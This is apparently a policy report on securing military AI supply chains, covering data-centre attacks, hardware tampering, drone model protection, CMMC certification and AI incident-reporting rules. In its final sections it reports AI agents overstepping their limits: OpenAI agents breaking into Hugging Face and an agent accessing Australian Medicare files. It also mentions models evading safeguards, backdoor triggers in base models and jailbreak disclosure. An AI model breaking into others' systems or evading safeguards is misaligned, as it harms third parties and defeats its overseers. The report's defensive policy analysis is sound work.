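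RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran deliberately targeted the UAE sites, and highly unlikely that it knew whether they did any military work. Commercial hosts therefore can't rely on a building's having only civilian customers to protect it from attack. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that days later an outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard listed 29 more technology sites as targets, including some belonging to Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

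### Copies, bunkers and air defence

The cheapest way to protect data is to keep a copy in a safe region, according to a Semafor article quoted in The Week's *Data centers*. For a machine-learning system, making the copy is easier than finding enough chips to run the model there, especially when other customers need them too. An army that relies on a hosted model would have to reserve machines elsewhere and practise switching to them. The spare copy also gives thieves another target, so the operator should encrypt it and keep the key in a different place.

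National law can prevent data from being moved abroad. The UAE generally has strict rules about where domestic companies keep data, but after the strikes it let some of them send data out of the country. Estonia prepared by setting up a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which holds copies of important state data under Estonian control. Armies would need similar agreements before a war, at least for classified footage.

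UAE officials have also suggested building data centres underground and placing drone defences beside them. Building underground would add to the cost of AI capacity, which is already at least $50 billion per gigawatt, according to Hindustan Times. Air defences have to work very well to be worth relying on. Iran launched more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, and defences that stopped 95 percent of them would still have let at least 140 through.

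Companies may not be allowed to defend themselves against air attack. CSIS's *What Are the Unintended Consequences of the U.S.-Iran Conflict* notes that local laws prohibit private air defences and electronic jamming. In the United States, jamming could disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing aircraft. Five federal departments signed an agreement on counter-drone technology in November, and aviation officials will review proposed systems for safety under it. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) reports that the departments did not publish the text.

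The SAFER SKIES Act lets trained state and local police act against drones at critical infrastructure. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complains that a single federal centre in Alabama does all the training. By July 2026 the centre had trained staff from only 46 agencies, according to *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026). If a guard spots a drone over an American data centre, there may therefore be nobody nearby who can legally bring it down.

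Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country. She also proposes faster intelligence sharing with those companies and government insurance if private policies exclude acts of war. The threat of retaliation would probably have done little to deter Iran in March, when the US was already attacking it. Insurance would help companies rebuild, but it can't restore lost data.

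### Who should provide the protection

The proposals differ mainly in how much of the work they leave to the company that runs the building.

| Arrangement | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | Builds quickly and can spread work over many regions | Has no air defence, and customers cannot easily check its security |
| Government standards for classified buildings | Established rules for walls, locks, alarms and shielding, with inspection | Suit rooms better than huge machine halls, and approval takes time |
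| High-security government data centres | Can plan for attacks by foreign states from the start | Cost a great deal, and a few sites hold everything |
| Commercial data centres on military land | A guarded perimeter and independent power | Put civilian customers beside a military target |

The United States already has detailed standards for the rooms in which officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. The Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would lead the work with help from industry. The plan also directed agencies to make more use of classified computing, but it did not itself order or fund any buildings.

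The Army has gone further with commercial data centres on its land, though it has opened none. In March 2026 it conditionally chose the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data-centre company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. DVIDS's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, an Army release, projects first operations in fiscal years 2027 and 2029. The companies would finance, build, run and eventually dismantle the sites. The selections only opened negotiations, and the Army had yet to settle the leases.

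On 19 November the Army asked for proposals at nine more bases, with 25-year leases. Bidders must offer a power plant and may add a data centre. The Army's first preference for a data centre is a secure facility that can handle classified work, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Army Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026). If the public grid fails, the site must have power again within an hour and keep it for at least 14 days. A 100-megawatt data centre would need 100 megawatt-hours of batteries or other backup to run through that hour.

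Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that most American bases will have to manage without outside supplies for at least three months. A data centre that met only the 14-day minimum could shut down about eleven weeks before the base around it ran out of supplies. The Army seems aware of the gap, since it prefers bidders who can offer up to 90 days, according to Holland & Knight's *Army's New SCI RFP Invites Power And Data Center Lease Proposals* (2026).

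Sharing a building also has legal consequences. RUSI explains that under the law of war, a military data centre is a lawful target and a purely civilian one is protected. An enemy may lawfully attack a shared one under certain conditions, including that the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. A bank that rents servers beside an army's targeting system therefore takes on some of the army's risk. Separate buildings would make the distinction clearer but would require duplicating some equipment. The Modern War Institute thinks that national borders shield American sites from all but the most aggressive attacks, so the problem is more pressing for bases abroad, although sabotage is possible anywhere.

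### From the factory to the rack

A well-guarded building can still contain counterfeit or altered hardware. *Counterfeit* parts are usually sold to make money. A dealer takes a used chip from scrap, sands off its markings, prints new ones and sells it as a better or newer model. The chip may then fail early. A US Senate inquiry in 2012 found about 1,800 cases in the defence supply chain, involving more than a million suspect parts. *Altered* parts are ones that somebody has changed to spy or sabotage. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe NSA staff intercepting network equipment in the post, adding surveillance devices and sending it on to the customer.

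To make tampering before installation harder, a buyer can order from the manufacturer or an authorised dealer and record every handover between factory and rack. The manufacturer lists the serial numbers and closes each crate with a numbered seal, and the data centre checks both on arrival. A broken seal shows that someone opened the crate, but not what they did. Tampering is still possible if the seal is intact, because the attacker may have copied it or worked inside the factory. X-raying a small sample of servers is also a weak check. If five servers in a delivery of 1,000 contain an implant and the buyer examines 50 at random, the chance of missing all five is about 0.95⁵, or 77 percent.

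Once a server is in place, a small security chip can help to check which software it started with:

1. The chip begins with a known value in its memory.
2. Before each program starts, the server calculates the program's hash. The chip joins this to the value it already holds, hashes the two together and keeps the result.
3. The data centre's control computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs its final value together with that number.
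4. The control computer compares the signed value with the one that the approved programs should produce.

Each result depends on the one before, so a single altered program changes the final value. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an old answer. The check does not detect when somebody takes over a program after it has started. Ordinary updates also change the value, so the control computer will lock out healthy servers if the operator forgets to add a new version to the list.

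Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial security hardware still does not deal properly with physical attacks. Someone who can open the server and connect equipment to its circuits may be able to defeat the hardware's check, so locks and escorts are still necessary.

### Equipment that an enemy can capture

A drone that lands behind enemy lines has no guards, and the enemy can study it in a laboratory for months. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that looked largely intact. A modern drone carrying a machine-learning model for spotting vehicles would also expose that model to the enemy, unless the army had prepared for the drone's loss.

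The army can encrypt the stored weights, but the drone needs the key to work. If the key stays on board permanently, a skilled enemy may extract it. Instead, a technician can load the key before take-off, and the drone can keep it only in memory that empties when the power fails. An enemy who recovers a drone that has crashed and lost power then cannot read the weights. However, a brief power cut in flight also wipes the key. If this happens on one flight in 200, an army that flies 1,000 missions will lose the model in the air about five times.

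Encryption also does not stop an enemy from switching on a captured drone and showing it pictures of painted lorries to see which ones it misses. To guard against this, the drone can require new authorisation at every start, or stop using the model after a set time without contact, for example 12 hours. Both rules would also disable a drone that its own side cannot contact because of jamming.

Erasure on tampering protects data on drones that come down with their power still on. Crews can't be relied on to erase data by hand. When an American EP-3 surveillance plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan in 2001, its crew failed to destroy all the secret material on board. Automatic erasure is fast if it targets the encryption key. Overwriting a 200-gigabyte model at half a gigabyte a second takes almost seven minutes, while wiping a 256-bit key takes a fraction of a second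 and leaves the encrypted file unreadable.

A hard landing or a cold night will sometimes set off the sensor that triggers the erasure. If each of 500 drones has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm per day, then about 48 of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent) will wipe themselves at least once over 100 days. If the enemy captures 20 drones in that time and erasure works on 18, false alarms will have wiped more than twice as many drones as captures did. That may be acceptable if a technician can reload the key in minutes at the base. It is much worse if the false alarms tend to happen in flight.

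The surest way to protect a sensitive model is to keep it at headquarters. A drone can then send its pictures to the model by radio and receive the answers. An enemy who captures the drone gets no weights, but an enemy who jams the link stops the drone from receiving answers. A small, less valuable model on board could take over until the link returns. It would make more mistakes, and an enemy who captured it could use it to design camouflage against the large model.

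## Whether security certification works, and who should check

An army can inspect security at its own bases, but it usually has to trust someone else's account of a supplier's security. Certification is meant to make that account reliable. CMMC is the biggest trial of certification in defence, and Section 1513 requires the Department of Defense to extend it to AI as far as feasible. CMMC covers ordinary computer security rather than models, but its history shows what happens when the department tries to check thousands of companies.

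### Levels and assessors

The programme has three levels, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits government programmes for Congress.

| Level | What the company handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-public information about a government contract | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110, from SP 800-171 | An outside assessor if the information is defence-related, otherwise the company itself, every three years |
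| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110, plus 24 aimed at skilled, persistent attackers | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm once a year that it still complies.

A company that assesses itself against SP 800-171 checks each requirement, calculates a score and posts it in a government database. It starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it fails to meet. The lowest possible score is −203, so the average deduction for a missed requirement is almost three points.

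An outside assessor is a private firm that the company hires and pays. The Cyber AB, a private body under contract to the department, authorises these firms, and each must first pass a Level 2 assessment by government staff. The government's assessors work for a centre in the Defense Contract Management Agency.

If the firm that labels drone pictures handled controlled images, it would probably need Level 2 with an outside assessor, who would check things like who can log in to the image server. But a perfect score would not show that the workers had labelled the lorries correctly, because SP 800-171 is about keeping information confidential. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, makes a similar complaint about factories, saying that CMMC does not even mention how to keep a production line running through a cyberattack (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry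 feedback on CMMC reform*). An AI version of CMMC would need new requirements for integrity and availability, and assessors who know how to check them.

### From the 2019 law to the pause

In 2019 the department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, found that contractors did not consistently follow the security rules in their contracts. Congress ordered a security framework that year, and the department launched CMMC in 2020 with five levels. Companies complained about complexity and cost, so the department cut the levels to three in 2021. The rule that put CMMC into contracts took effect on 10 November 2025 and began Phase 1, which requires only self-assessments. Phase 2 would have brought in outside assessors a year later. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* lists Level 3 certification in 2027 and full implementation in 2028 as the rest of the schedule.

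Davies suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, citing prohibitive costs, and officials also pointed to a shortage of assessors. Contracting officers had to remove outside and government assessments from solicitations at once and from existing contracts at the next convenient change. A memorandum of 3 September formalised the pause. The pause removed most of the checking, but the 110 requirements still apply, and the department enforces them through self-assessments and selected government assessments.

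Davies also set up a task force to review the programme within 60 days. Its request for comment drew over 1,100 responses, totalling more than 10,000 pages. More than half favoured the pause and some degree of reform. This is a clear sign of discontent, but the responses are not a representative sample of the roughly 200,000 companies that supply the department, because respondents chose to write in and some spoke for whole groups.

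Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the programme's long-standing problems. On 18 November Lyndon Lattie, who runs a small company called SmartCert, told a House subcommittee that in his view the task force's main conclusion was that clearer marking of controlled information would do most to reduce the number of companies that face these costs.

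### Where the money goes

MeriTalk reports that Lattie's five-person company received a quote of just under $200,000, or about $40,000 per employee. The quote covered preparing for a Level 2 assessment, paying the assessor and fixing anything that would prevent the company from passing.

The US Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 with an outside assessor and $388,600 with self-assessment, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). If the two figures describe similar firms, dropping the assessor saves $205,200, or about a third. The rest goes to security measures and paperwork that are still required during the pause. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment alone would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, so the Small Business Administration is probably counting more than the assessor's fee.

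Much of the cost depends on how many of a company's systems fall under the rules. The government recognises more than 100 kinds of controlled unclassified information, from weapons data to archaeological sites, and officials often mark it badly. Federal News Network's *CMMC review* (2026) quotes complaints from several industry groups and a federal office for small businesses. The office found that the department had sometimes treated public information as controlled. A company that is unsure what counts will tend to protect everything. If the army marked all 100,000 of its drone pictures as controlled when only 3,000 revealed anything sensitive, the labelling firm would have to secure all of them.

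Better marking will not help every supplier. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machining company in Georgia, told the same hearing that a supplier cannot make a part from an engineering drawing with the sensitive details blacked out. Lattie and another witness suggested secure online workspaces, so that suppliers would not need to build their own protected systems. These workspaces would suit image labelling, because workers could label images on the army's servers without downloading them.

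A Senate proposal for the fiscal year 2027 defence act would give small companies grants of up to $100,000 for Level 2 assessments and cap the total at $50 million. That is enough for 500 full grants, while the department says its rules affect more than 120,000 small businesses.

### Too few assessors

Even companies willing to pay might have had to wait for an assessment. By March 2026 the programme had 103 authorised assessment firms and had issued 1,074 Level 2 certificates, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a running record by Secureframe, which sells compliance software. If 50,000 suppliers needed a new certificate every three years, the firms would have to carry out about 16,700 assessments a year, or about three a week each. Experts told Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, that the department needed thousands of assessors.

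GAO had warned about this four months before the pause. It found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors and was relying on waivers, which could defeat the programme's purpose if officials used them often. An AI regime would start with even fewer assessors. GAO's list of what a lead assessor needs includes years of experience in cybersecurity, management and auditing, but does not include machine-learning experience.

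### Who carried on without the requirement

Redspin, a company that helps contractors prepare for CMMC and sells assessments, surveyed the industry in summer 2026. It found that 78.2 percent of respondents were continuing towards certification or already had a Level 2 certificate, and 21.9 percent had delayed or significantly slowed their efforts (MeriTalk, 2026). Redspin presents this as support for independent checks, but it has an interest in that conclusion, and companies that answer its surveys are probably keener on certification than most. The 78.2 percent also includes companies that had finished before the pause, so it overstates how many chose to continue.

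Some of those that went on may have had little choice. Large contractors decide what to ask of their suppliers, and only 23.3 percent of those surveyed were relaxing their demands, while 39.5 percent had yet to decide. L3Harris Missile Solutions had told its suppliers in April to send proof of certification by 30 July. Lockheed Martin is less strict and lets suppliers skip its security questionnaire if they report a Level 2 assessment, whether they did it themselves or had an outside assessor do it. For that purpose, a self-assessment is as useful to the supplier as an outside one and costs much less.

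### Whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches

There is very little public evidence on breaches. The Redspin survey comes closest, but it measures opinion. Three quarters of respondents saw some value in Level 2 beyond winning contracts, and 58.3 percent of those, or about 44 percent of all respondents, said it had improved their security.

A better test would compare breaches at certified and uncertified companies. If 5 percent of uncertified companies suffered a breach each year and certification halved that rate, a year's data on 1,000 companies of each kind would show about 50 breaches at the uncertified companies and 25 at the certified ones, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But companies do not notice every breach. If they found only one in five, the counts would be 10 and 5, and chance could easily explain the difference.

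The comparison could also be biased in either direction. Careful companies tend to get certified first, which would make the certificate look more effective than it is. They also watch their networks more closely and find more intrusions, which would make it look less effective than it is.

The department is well placed to do this work, because it holds the scores and contractors must report cyber incidents to it within 72 hours. It could compare the same companies before and after certification. A single incident can't replace that comparison. In August 2026, for example, IEH, which makes connectors for Patriot missiles, disclosed that an attacker had used phishing to get into an employee's mailbox. That breach would help to judge the programme only if someone considered it alongside IEH's score and the records of similar firms that had no breach. The pause came eight months into Phase 1,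 when there was still little to compare.

Davies, who does not expect much from certificates, told a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment describes one moment and attackers keep working. She is right that a visit every three years has limits. But a self-assessment also describes one moment, so removing the outside assessor does not fix this.

### When companies grade themselves

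Self-assessment depends on companies reporting their own failings honestly. In June 2026, LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, agreed to pay $507,144 over claims that it had billed the Navy while ignoring required security measures. Government assessors had given it a score of −170 on a scale that runs from −203 to 110.

The ILC case is larger and shows more of how such failures stay hidden. On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced that ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace would pay $13 million to settle similar allegations about work for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that, according to the government, consultants told ILC in 2018 that dozens of required measures were missing. Their findings implied a score of −59, and a second review in 2024 implied 21, still far below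 110. During that time ILC allegedly went for long periods without a proper security plan and failed to submit valid scores. The companies admitted no liability, and the government did not allege that anyone had broken in.

An outside check helps the buyer only if the buyer sees the result. ILC's consultants were outsiders and apparently found the problems, but they were working for ILC, and the government did not get an accurate score.

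The government brought both cases under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover money from anyone who knowingly bills it on false grounds. Private citizens can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. ILC's former director of cybersecurity did so and will receive $2.35 million, or 18 percent of the settlement. This is a cheap way to find false reports because it relies on experts who already have access to the evidence. But it is slow, as the alleged failings began almost nine years before the settlement. It also depends on an informed insider, and a five-person firm with no director of cybersecurity may not have one.

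How well the law deters cheating depends on the chance of getting caught. A small firm that saves $388,600 by skipping the work altogether, and risks a settlement the size of LOGZONE's, would still come out ahead on average unless that chance was above 77 percent. A 3 percent chance of a settlement the size of ILC's would be enough to deter it, though a small firm could never pay $13 million. These estimates leave out legal fees and lost contracts, which also deter cheating. The two settlements also don't show how common false reporting is, since the government pursues only the cases it hears about.

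The act could be used to enforce AI security requirements in the same way, but only where a contract makes them specific enough for someone to prove that a company has not met them. A false claim that the company logs every access to the weights is easy to disprove, but a claim that the model resists evasion is harder to disprove unless the contract says which attacks it must withstand.

### Checks on the civilian side

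The federal government plans to let most civilian contractors attest to their own security. A rule proposed in June 2026 would extend requirements for protecting controlled information to nearly all federal suppliers, with no outside or government assessments. LOGZONE and ILC are good reasons to doubt that self-attestation will be enough.

Some states are moving the other way for AI. Illinois law requires annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, three times as often as CMMC assessments, although a developer may still release several models between audits. California has provided for a register of AI auditors, which should make them easier to find and compare. The register's value will depend on its requirements for listing. CMMC's list of assessment firms is credible because each firm has passed a government assessment of its own security and its staff have passed exams. Outside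 auditors are also part of the voluntary White House accord.

### Matching the assessor to the risk

No single kind of assessor does well on everything that matters here.

| Who checks | Cost | Independence | Skill | Access to secret information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Lowest | None | Knows its own systems, but a small firm may have no specialist | Sees its own secrets, but seldom intelligence about attackers |
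| A private assessor it pays | High for a small firm | Partial, since the assessor can refuse a certificate but needs clients | Trained in ordinary security, seldom in attacks on models | Needs a clearance for classified work |
| A government assessor | Falls mostly on taxpayers | Strong, unless the department is in a hurry for the product | Can call on military red teams | The best of the four |
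| An auditor under a state law | Returns every year | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Few people have it yet | A state cannot grant clearance for federal secrets |

For low-risk suppliers, self-assessment with random government checks seems to be the best value. If the government visited 2 percent of 50,000 companies each year, it would need 1,000 assessments a year instead of 16,700. A company that cheated for six years would have about an 11 percent chance of a visit (1 − 0.98⁶), so to deter cheating, the penalty would have to be about nine times what the company saved. The labelling firm could count as low-risk if it worked on the army's servers.

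Private assessors make more sense for suppliers in the middle, such as the company that makes the vehicle spotter. The department could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the assessor and paying the fee, which would also save small firms money. It would still need to test whether different assessors reach the same verdict. The Cyber AB, which depends on the programme, defends the use of private assessors but wants to reduce "inconsistent conformity interpretations".

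Software could do part of this work. The pause has revived interest in break-in tests run by AI, which would be cheap enough to repeat every week and would answer Davies's complaint about snapshots. McGraw, in *AI penetration testing cannot replace independent cybersecurity assurance*, rejects them as a replacement. The tests can find an open port on a server, but they can't check whether the company vetted the engineer who holds the password.

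Government assessors should check the hosts of frontier models, because the attackers to plan for are foreign intelligence services and much of what the government knows about them is classified. CMMC already uses government assessors at Level 3, though the pause has stopped contracts from requiring it. The assessors would need help from people who attack models professionally, and strict limits on what they could access. An assessor with a copy of the weights is one more person a spy could bribe, so the host should show assessors its access logs and let them try to get past its controls, but not give them a copy of the weights.

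## What companies should report, to whom and how fast

Between assessments, an army learns about a problem at a supplier only if somebody reports it. The problem may be a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, or an incident such as the theft of a model's weights. The supplier may not be the first to know of either, because others use the same technology.

### Flaws that cross from one sector to the other

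The supermarket and the army in the earlier example use the same image classifier, so a sticker that makes it misread a box in a warehouse may reveal a weakness that an enemy could exploit against the army with paint. Two firms that have never dealt with each other can also share a flaw if they started from the same downloaded model, dataset or code library. Dempsey warns in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that even separate models can share a weakness.

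Suppose 40 products, some civilian and some military, use a base model with a hidden trigger, and each owner has an independent 5 percent chance of noticing it in a year. An owner working alone will probably miss it for a decade. But the chance that at least one of the 40 finds it within a year is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent, and if the owners warn one another, the rest will learn of it too.

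Owners of machine-learning systems seldom share warnings about flaws. Musser and colleagues report that participants from industry and government at a 2022 workshop wanted to exchange information regularly but had no specialised forum they trusted. Organisations also had no standard way to track their models and datasets, so someone who found a flaw might not know whom to warn.

### Weaknesses without a patch

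A researcher who finds a bug in ordinary software usually tells the maker and gives it time to write a patch before publishing. The bug then gets a number in the CVE catalogue. Many companies invite such reports and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. The US government's first scheme to pay for bug reports, Hack the Pentagon, began in 2016.

Dempsey and Grotto (2021), in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, recommend that vulnerability disclosure and management policies explicitly cover models, algorithms and training data. They think that weaknesses in AI already count as security flaws, because they threaten confidentiality, integrity or availability, but that many organisations will overlook them unless the policy mentions AI.

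The usual waiting period before publishing a flaw makes less sense for a model, because there may be no known repair, however long the researcher stays quiet. Catalogue numbers are also hard to assign, because many weaknesses come from widely used methods that nobody owns, whereas a particular model usually has an owner who can answer for it. An entry for a paint pattern that fools most image classifiers would have no single product or maker to name and no patch to recommend. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2021) explores how the existing system might adapt.

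Some AI flaws fit the catalogue. One entry concerns an email filter made by the security company Proofpoint. The filter put its scores in message headers, and outsiders could use them to build a copy of the model and design emails that would get through. The entry names the product and gives a cut-off date, so customers could check whether the flaw affected them. Dempsey and Grotto see no reason to delay disclosure until somebody has adapted the catalogue for the harder cases.

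CSET's *Securing AI* suggests that vulnerability disclosures go to users as well as the maker, and focus on limiting the damage. It also suggests including a working attack more often than is usual for software, because customers adapt their models and need to test their own versions. For example, an army could test whether a paint pattern that fools a vehicle-recognition model also fools its own version. An enemy who obtained the report could use the pattern too, which is a good reason to send working attacks only to known users.

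Makers and researchers may also disagree about whether something is a flaw. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a formal process for settling such disputes and defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. That definition would give the adjudicator a standard to apply, but a company could avoid findings against it by describing its model vaguely.

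Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no established channel for researchers to disclose problems. Other companies have a channel but restrict what researchers can say. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, researchers who want to join some reward programmes for jailbreaks must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may tell outsiders nothing without the developer's consent. Without that consent, someone who signed could not warn the army about a jailbreak in a model it uses.

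Employees often see problems before outsiders do. A bipartisan bill from May 2025 would protect staff at AI companies from retaliation for reporting security weaknesses, but it was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### The proposed information-sharing centre

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), to be led by the Department of Homeland Security, that would spread AI security warnings across critical industries. Banks, power companies and other industries already have such centres, whose members share warnings about attacks. By early December 2026 there seemed to be no public sign that the AI-ISAC had opened.

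The administration has meanwhile created a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for a related problem: the large number of software bugs that AI models can now find. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of Defense run it under the executive order of 2 June 2026. It checks reports, removes duplicates and passes confirmed bugs to the people who can fix them. Participation is voluntary.

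The Gold Eagle clearinghouse could warn both the supermarket and the army about a bug in a code library their classifier uses. It does not seem to cover paint patterns, which exploit a weakness in the model rather than in ordinary software. It therefore fills only part of the gap that the AI-ISAC was supposed to close.

CISA's role is also uncertain. It helps run Gold Eagle but is not on the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that calls for CISA to lead the protection of models and data centres.

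### What S. 5601 would add to the existing duty

Incidents are easier to regulate than flaws because defence contractors already have to report them. Under DFARS, the US defence procurement rules, a contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects protected defence information or the system that holds it. The contractor must also report incidents that affect its ability to provide support the Department of Defense has designated as critical to operations. It must keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that investigators can examine them.

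This leaves out much of what can go wrong with a model, such as a lorry painted so that the model misidentifies it, or the theft of the model's weights from a server that holds no protected information.

On 29 September 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, a bill that would close part of this gap. It would cover companies that meet two tests (The Vanguard USA, 2026). A company must have, or be seeking, Department of Defense contracts for AI worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did.

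A company with $150 million in contracts and hardly any research of its own would therefore qualify if it built its product on a frontier model. The vehicle spotter's maker, with a $5 million contract, would not qualify. The labelling firm would not qualify either, although a bribed worker there could corrupt the model.

| | Existing DFARS duty | S. 5601 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Contractors of any size with the clause in their contract | AI suppliers that meet both tests |
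| What they report | Cyber incidents affecting protected information, its systems or critical support | Anything that presents an acute national security risk, such as stolen weights; also serious model flaws and worrying behaviour |
| Deadline | 72 hours from discovery | 72 hours for acute risks; seven days for flaws and behaviour, once the company finds that the problem is material |
| Regular updates | None | Security information with every bid, recertified at least every 90 days |
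| Status | In force | Referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee |

The regular updates would describe how the company vets staff, controls access, secures its supply chain and prevents theft or tampering. Vincent adds that the company would have to disclose who has access to the weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. These disclosures would give the department some of the information about suppliers that buyers now lack, though all of it would be self-reported.

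The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days after enactment to write the regulations. After receiving a 72-hour notice, the Secretary would have seven days to inform the House and Senate Armed Services committees, so Congress could hear of an acute risk within ten days of its discovery.

In June, Representative Ronny Jackson proposed a lighter approach in an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) has no spending threshold and could reach many smaller suppliers, but it offers them only voluntary guidance on insider threats. Banks has also asked the department to start gathering information without waiting for a law. His letter of 7 October cited a former Google engineer's conviction for economic espionage but identified no new case at the department's AI suppliers, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China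 threat in military AI models*.

### When the 72 hours begin

A reporting deadline depends on which event starts the clock. OpenAI's agents probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's August report. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. Counting in whole days, a 72-hour period for OpenAI could have ended on 14, 16, 19 or 23 July, depending on whether it began with the start of the attack, the end of the attack, Hugging Face's disclosure or OpenAI's tracing of the breach.

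| Event that starts the clock | Date | End of the 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The attack begins | 11 July | 14 July |
| The attack ends | 13 July | 16 July |
| The victim announces a breach | 16 July | 19 July |
| OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | 20 July | 23 July |

The first three deadlines would have passed before OpenAI made the connection. Starting the clock at discovery avoids this problem, but a company with poor monitoring then gets more time to report than one that spots trouble at once. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 takes a middle course, starting its 72 hours when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Under that wording, lawyers could still argue whether Hugging Face's announcement gave OpenAI enough reason to suspect its own agents.

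The other incident took longer to come to light. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI learned of the access, they would have ended no later than 3 September. If they had started only when the company understood which files were involved or how serious the matter was, the deadline would depend on when that happened.

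These events took place before S. 5601 was introduced, and its 72-hour rule might not have applied to them anyway. In both cases an agent got into somebody else's system, and the bill is mainly about threats to American defence. The seven-day rule for worrying behaviour seems to fit better, but the seven days start only when the company decides that the behaviour is material. The notice would also go to the Department of Defense, and that alone would not have alerted Australia.

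A rule could reduce these arguments by requiring two reports. The company would send a short notice as soon as it had reason to suspect an incident, even before it knew the cause, and a fuller account later. Hugging Face could then have reported the break-in without naming an attacker, and OpenAI could have supplied the missing part. But companies would report more false alarms.

### The risks of reporting

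The collected reports would be worth stealing. Under S. 5601, the Department of Defense would hold descriptions of how the largest AI suppliers guard their weights and who has access to them, which would help a foreign spy choose whom to bribe. In May, some technology companies were already reluctant to give the White House sensitive information, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. The department could reduce the risk by asking for job categories instead of names and storing the reports on a classified network.

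Companies also worry that a report will become evidence in a lawsuit. A company that recertifies every 90 days signs about four statements a year, and a knowingly false one could lead to a case like those against LOGZONE and ILC. Companies that report honestly have some protection. Under the existing defence rules, officials may not treat a report by itself as proof of inadequate security. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also shields companies from some lawsuits over threat information they share, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) noted in mid-November that the act was close to expiring.

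Several proposals in Congress touch on this problem. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks want companies to work together on AI security threats, and their amendment in the Congressional Record includes terms on antitrust law, which can make competitors wary of sharing information. A House bill would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including some that involve AI. The board's findings would not expose anyone to liability, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Companies that keep quiet also face legal risks, since the Federal Trade Commission has treated a failure to deal with reported flaws as an unfair business practice, as Dempsey and Grotto note.

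The organisation that receives the reports may not be able to keep up with them. In 2021 the main US database of software flaws gained about 1,500 entries a month. If checking each one took two hours, the work would occupy about 19 full-time staff (3,000 hours a month ÷ 160 hours per person). Ten times as many reports, which AI tools could plausibly produce, would need about 190 staff. Gold Eagle removes duplicates, which helps, but somebody still has to assess the remaining reports.

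S. 5601 would probably produce fewer routine reports. If it covered ten companies, the department would receive about 40 recertifications a year. The duty to report any "development" that presents an acute risk could be a larger burden. A cautious company might report everything unusual an agent did, and the department could overlook the one report about stolen weights.

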